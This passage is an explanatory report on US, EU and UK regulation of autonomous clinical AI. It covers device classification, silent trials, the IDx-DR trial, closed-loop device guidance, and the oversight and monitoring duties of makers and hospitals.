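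Utah is meanwhile drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language of 24 November that sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- Directive systems act before a provider reviews the action, under an approved written protocol.
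- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Under the draft bill, meaningful review means that a provider evaluates each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it, so checking 10% of renewals afterwards wouldn't count. The company behind a system would be held responsible as a health provider, with no special protection from malpractice claims. The draft has no bill number yet, and even if it passes, it can't settle whether such a tool is a medical device under federal law.

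### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Regulation 2017/745, whether software is a medical device also depends on the purpose its maker intends. The regulation's definition of a device includes software and lists monitoring, prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes. General-purpose software isn't a device even when a hospital uses it, and neither is lifestyle software, so ordinary security and building-management software isn't covered, as in the United States.

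The main difference from US law is that the EU has no exemption for advice that a clinician can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a device, even though it doesn't act on the body. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of software that is not a device. The advisory version of the dose-lowering system would therefore be a device in the EU but might not be one in the United States.

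Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the software's risk class, from I (least strictly regulated) to III (most strictly regulated). Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is normally in IIa, or in IIb if changes in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

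Taken literally, the rule would put much software in class III, because a wrong decision about many drugs can kill. EU guidance softens this by making the class also depend on how much the software contributes to the decision. For a critical illness, it suggests class IIa for software that informs care, IIb for software that drives care, for example by detecting early signs of the illness, and III for software that diagnoses or treats. The three versions of the dose-lowering system would then be in IIa, IIb and III respectively, if failing kidneys count as critical. The EU scale follows the stages of a rollout better than the American exclusion does, because each increase in the software's authority can raise its class. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put more software in lower classes.

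Great Britain's rules derive from an older EU directive with no equivalent of Rule 11. They cover software with a medical purpose, but much advisory software falls in class I, where the maker itself declares that the product complies. The same product would be in at least class IIa in the EU and in Northern Ireland, which follows the EU regulation. The British regulator, the MHRA, has said it intends to move more software into higher classes. Until it does, a British hospital can tell little from a class I label about how much outside scrutiny the software has had.

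### The status of silent testing

A sepsis alarm running in monitor-only mode is still a medical device because its purpose hasn't changed. The legal status of a monitor-only test depends mostly on the purpose of the test. The table shows the usual status for each purpose in the United States.

| Purpose of the silent run | Usual status |
|---|---|
| Check an authorised product, or one that isn't a device, for the hospital's own use | Quality improvement, so neither research nor a clinical investigation |
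| Produce general knowledge, for example for a journal | Research, which normally needs review by an ethics board |
| Test whether an unauthorised device is safe or effective, or support an application to the FDA | Clinical investigation |

For the last group, the FDA exempts many diagnostic products from most of its rules on device investigations. To qualify, the test must be non-invasive, and nobody may use the result for diagnosis without confirming it by an established method. A silent trial of an alarm usually meets these conditions, because doctors never see the output. The exemption fits the dose-lowering system less well, because it is meant to treat patients rather than diagnose them. A silent trial of that system would more likely count as an investigation without significant risk, which needs approval from an ethics board but not from the FDA. The board can often waive individual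 consent when the risk is minimal.

The EU regulation defines a clinical investigation as a systematic study that involves one or more human subjects and assesses a device's safety or performance. It is less clear whether a patient is a subject when software only reads their record, because the regulation circularly defines a subject as someone who takes part in a clinical investigation. A maker that wants to use the results for an EU certificate should therefore ask the national authority before the trial starts.

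In the United Kingdom, a hospital that only wants to know how well its own service works is doing a service evaluation, which doesn't need research ethics approval. A study meant to produce general findings is research. If the product has no British or EU certificate and the maker wants evidence for one, the MHRA may also need to be notified of a clinical investigation.

Data protection law applies everywhere, even if no patient's care changes. The regulatory status of the test can change during a rollout. The US exemption for diagnostic products stops applying once an unauthorised tool moves to approval mode and clinicians start to act on its proposals, unless they confirm each result by another method.

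## What device rules require of a tool that acts on its own

Before selling a medical device, a maker usually needs an authorisation from the FDA or a certificate under European or British rules. The authorisation covers a product and a stated use, but it doesn't determine when a particular hospital should stop reviewing the product's actions.

### The three American routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The class, and whether a similar device already exists, determine the route to market.

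| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | A similar device, called the predicate, is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special controls the FDA sets for that type of device, make it reasonably safe and effective |
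| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that this device is safe and effective |

Changing a device from giving advice to acting automatically can make the new version ineligible for 510(k) clearance. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any new technology must not raise different questions about safety. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical dose-lowering system already sells a version that advises a pharmacist. A version that lowers doses by itself takes over the pharmacist's decision and raises the new question of what happens to patients when nobody checks the dose. The maker would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval. If the advisory version was never legally a device, it can't serve as a predicate.

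A tool that acts on its own also needs different evidence from an advisory one. A trial of an advisory tool can measure how well doctors perform with its help, but a trial of an autonomous tool has to measure how well the tool performs alone, when operated by the staff who will run it.

Greater autonomy doesn't automatically put a device on the FDA's strictest review route. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that oversight and the consequences of error affect how much evidence a device needs, but don't alone determine its class or route. This is a fair description of current law. The first pump that adjusted background insulin automatically needed premarket approval, the strictest route, in 2016, but in 2019 the FDA put a newer type of insulin controller in Class II, the middle risk class.

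### IDx-DR and its trial

IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It is used in primary care offices and gives the doctor an instruction either to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in a year. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR.

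The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care offices. The company froze the software before the trial began. Office staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three experts who couldn't see the software's results then graded the photographs by majority vote.

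The table shows the 819 people for whom both the software and the experts produced a result.

| | Needs a specialist | No disease, or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar, and correcting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. The pass marks, discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% and 82.5%. The corrected sensitivity passed, but its plausible range was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

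Another 40 people had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues say this would still have ruled out performance that the trial had defined as inferior. The software couldn't grade the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom needed a specialist. The FDA's instructions tell doctors to retest or refer such patients at once, which is a safe way to escalate.

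About 4% of the people whom the software cleared needed to see a specialist. This is more acceptable than it sounds, because the software found 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease, and those it missed should be tested again a year later. A positive result also leads only to a referral, so nobody is treated based on the software's result alone. Few other autonomous tools deal with such a slow disease and take such a mild action.

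A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by beginners, and less selective recruitment of patients. Without a trial in real medical offices, the FDA would have seen only the higher figure.

The software in the trial looks for only one disease, and it didn't flag six people whose optic nerves had a shape that can indicate glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had glaucoma. A specialist looking at the same photographs might have noticed the signs, but that chance is lost when no human reads them.

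### Conditions and later devices

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision to authorise the IDx-DR device. The special controls require clinical data collected under realistic conditions, tests of how much results vary between users and cameras, and proof that the user training works. The authorisation covers a single camera model.

According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the FDA's decision lets later makers use IDx-DR as a predicate. A competitor, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020. Trials have continued despite the 510(k) route. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

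The evidence submitted for changes to IDx-DR has depended on the type of change. When the company changed the user interface, it submitted software tests and a study of whether untrained staff could still take good photographs. According to Innolitics, the company submitted no new clinical data and relied on the original trial. The company ran a new clinical study for a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company enrolled patients at eight primary care sites in 2023 and that the FDA advised on the study's design.

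### The guidance on closed-loop devices

IDx-DR acts once and stops, whereas a closed-loop device repeatedly measures something in the body and adjusts a treatment in response. Examples include ventilators that change the oxygen level and pumps that adjust blood pressure drugs. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives makers of these devices detailed but non-binding advice.

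The maker first analyses what could go wrong, starting with the patient. People respond differently to the same drug, and one person's response changes with illness, other treatments or a new position in bed. The maker also has to compare the device's method with normal care. A doctor may examine the whole patient before changing a dose, while the device may use a single measurement.

Parts of the device can also fail or respond too slowly. A sensor accurate enough to display a number may not be accurate enough to control drug delivery. The FDA therefore recommends that makers check recalls and incident reports for every component they buy, and watch for later changes by suppliers.

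The third source of hazards is the user, and the FDA lists automation bias, reduced vigilance, a poorer grasp of the patient's condition and loss of skill. It acknowledges that makers can't always predict these errors before people use the device in realistic conditions, so it recommends recording how users respond to faults during clinical studies.

Closed-loop control can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a pump keeps the blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The low-pressure alarm doesn't sound because the pressure isn't low. The FDA recommends that the device show how much treatment it has delivered and warn staff when it is close to its limits.

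If a sensor comes loose and the device falls back to a fixed dose, as some insulin systems do, it should show the user why automatic control stopped, how much drug the patient has had and how the vital signs have changed. The maker has to allow for the user's reaction time, so a fallback that needs a nurse's response within 30 seconds isn't safe if the nurse may be in another room. Before automatic control resumes, the user should enter any treatment given by hand. Otherwise the device could exceed a safety limit without detecting it.

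The total dose limit should count any drug already given that hasn't yet taken effect. The maker then tests the complete device under the worst plausible combinations of patient, fault and setting. These tests can use simulations, animals or patients, and they should check whether users can do the tasks required of them in the fallback state.

The guidance makes no recommendations on machine learning or on the design of clinical studies, and refers makers to the agency for both. It also fits the dose-lowering system poorly, because that system changes an order and a nurse gives the drug. A hospital could still use the guidance as a list of questions for the supplier.

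### Whether an update plan could cover a change of stage

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree on updates with the FDA in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original submission, and the maker can then release the listed changes without a new one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still need a new submission.

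Suppose the dose-lowering system has authorisation for approval mode only. Its maker proposes a plan under which the software may act alone at any hospital where it has made 1,000 proposals without a serious error. The plan would look like this:

| Part of the plan | Proposed content | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Remove the pharmacist's approval | The software now makes the treatment decision |
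| Method | 1,000 proposals without a serious error | The pharmacist may have stopped the errors |
| Effects | Faster dose changes, same accuracy | Approval mode can't show the harm from errors that nobody stops |

The first problem is probably fatal, because changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The maker could argue that both modes serve the same medical purpose, but it would still have to solve the other two problems.

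A better option is to apply for both modes at the start. The first application would include evidence for automatic action, and the FDA could require each hospital to begin in approval mode and meet a criterion before switching. An update plan would cover smaller changes within each mode, such as retraining the model for a new laboratory method. The maker would have to gather more evidence before its first sale, which it presumably hoped to avoid.

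### Unfinished guidance and monitoring after sale

The main American guidance on AI devices, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It proposes what makers should submit and how they should manage risk throughout a product's life. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its second-tier list. In October 2026 the FDA made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

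JD Supra reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The guidance covered whether a program's output was related to the disease, whether the program processed its data correctly, and whether the results were accurate in the intended patients. Makers still need evidence to meet the legal standard, but they now have less general advice on how to provide it.

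After a sale, American device makers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. These rules work badly for missed disease, because if IDx-DR wrongly clears a patient, nobody knows to complain until a later examination finds the damage. No general rule requires the maker to keep measuring accuracy at every site.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering competence tests similar to those for doctors. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, and doesn't address whether the ideas need new legal powers.

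In its discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, the FDA rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin also ranks as high risk, although a person still has to act on it.

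Evidence could come from past data, monitor-only operation, actors playing patients, expert review of real cases or a prospective study. So a hospital's silent trial could also provide evidence to the FDA, but the agency hasn't said when such a trial would be enough. The Chamber of Commerce has asked it for examples.

### Certificates and the AI Act in the European Union

ChestLink has had a European certificate in class IIb since 2022. A maker in this class can't certify its own product. It needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. The usual process has four parts:

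1. The maker compiles technical documents, a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation.
2. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the documents for a representative product from each group.
3. The notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the maker can then apply the CE mark.
4. The notified body audits the maker at least once a year and has to approve substantial changes.

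The maker must also collect data after sale, update a safety report every year and report serious incidents.

When ChestLink received its certificate, AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* repeated the company's claim that the tool had made no clinically relevant errors on more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites. The later Danish and Birmingham studies both found such errors.

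The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk devices, which include any AI device that a notified body must assess, such as ChestLink. Their design must let people understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under the Act, oversight should be proportionate to the risk and the degree of autonomy, so a person doesn't have to approve every X-ray report. But people need to be able to tell when to stop the device, so a hospital using ChestLink would also need something like the random rereading that Nash and colleagues propose.

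The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. A hospital in this position must:

- follow the maker's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support
- make sure that the input data suit the purpose, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the maker if it appears dangerous
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months

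The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, delayed these duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has separately proposed changing the device rules so that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. A hospital that starts a rollout now could therefore reach the stage where the tool acts on its own before the duties begin, and some of them may never apply.

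### The AI Airlock in the United Kingdom

The MHRA set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where its device rules don't fit AI. Companies test products with the regulator and the health service, but taking part doesn't give them permission to sell anything. The pilot included Philips software that summarises radiology reports and a Newton's Tree service that monitors the performance of hospital AI.

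The pilot mainly covered statements that language models invent, explanations of AI output, and ways to detect declining performance after release. Its findings mostly concern gaps in rules and test methods, not how often patients come to harm. The two products above inform people rather than act on patients, so the pilot provides little evidence about automatic action. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators were still discussing better-suited frameworks in October 2026.

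### Duties of the maker and the hospital

Approval of a product leaves a lot of uncertainty about how well it will work at any one site. The IDx-DR trial included 198 people with disease at ten offices, or about 20 per office. If the software found 17 of 20 at one office, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference between sites, but with so few patients at each, they could easily have missed one.

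The table shows who has to do what under the device and AI rules.

| Task | Who has the duty |
|---|---|
| Show that the product works for its stated use | Maker |
| Explain its limits and provide instructions | Maker |
| Report deaths that the device may have caused | Maker, and in the United States also the hospital |
| Provide trained people to oversee it | Hospital, in the EU from August 2028 |
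| Monitor it at each site | Hospital in the EU from August 2028, with no fixed method; nobody specifically in the United States |
| Run a silent trial on local patients | Nobody, unless the authorisation requires it |
| Decide when approval of each action can end | Nobody, if the authorised use covers both modes |
| Keep staff able to work without the device | Nobody |

England partly fills the gap with a standard called DCB0160. It requires health organisations to assess the clinical risks of new health software, keep a record of hazards and appoint a clinician responsible for safety. But it doesn't specify how many cases to check or what error rate is acceptable.

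Ordinary negligence law may impose duties that device rules don't. A hospital that let a tool act on its own without any local test could have trouble defending itself after an injury. But a court would rule only after the harm, and the hospital wouldn't know in advance how much testing was enough.

Contracts can assign some of the missing duties. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional. Liability provides compensation for harm but doesn't help detect it. A hospital could also require the supplier to give notice of every update, keep the previous version available and share results from similar sites.

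The division of duties is least clear when a hospital builds its own AI, because the hospital is then both maker and user. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The centres would still be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

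### The cases for more and less control before sale

In a discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, the advice varied widely.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, argues for less control before sale. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers later versions and patients the study never included. Innolitics would gain from this change because it helps companies build such devices and bring them to market, but its point about versions is sound. A single study would have missed most of the updates and local differences described so far.

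Delay can also harm patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and cite studies in which specialists' examinations detected between 33% and 73% of disease. If 500 of 1,000 people who need a specialist have an examination that detects 73% of disease, doctors find 365 of them. If primary care offices photograph 800 and the software detects 87%, it finds about 700. The figure of 800 is invented, and patients still have to attend their referrals, but delaying a tool like this by a year could cause some people to lose their sight.

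The argument for more control is that the tool can miss disease, and routine monitoring may not reveal this for years. Someone would have to give about 190 cleared patients the full expert examination to have an 80% chance of noticing that IDx-DR's share of wrongly cleared patients had doubled from 4% to 8%. A manufacturer could arrange those examinations across many sites, but a single office couldn't, and neither is currently required to.

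*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA has previously offered to rely on data collected after a device goes on sale, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. That reluctance is reasonable while monitoring remains largely voluntary. If a manufacturer promises monitoring to start selling sooner, the regulator needs the power to stop the tool from acting on its own when the results don't arrive.

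The Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because sharp boundaries encourage makers to design around them. The American Medical Association also supports risk-based oversight. By that standard, software that drafts a report for a radiologist could go on sale with less evidence, since the radiologist will see many of its mistakes the same day. Software that closes cases by itself should first be tested in a prospective trial in ordinary clinics, as IDx-DR was, and its maker should have to pay for regular expert checks of the patients it clears.
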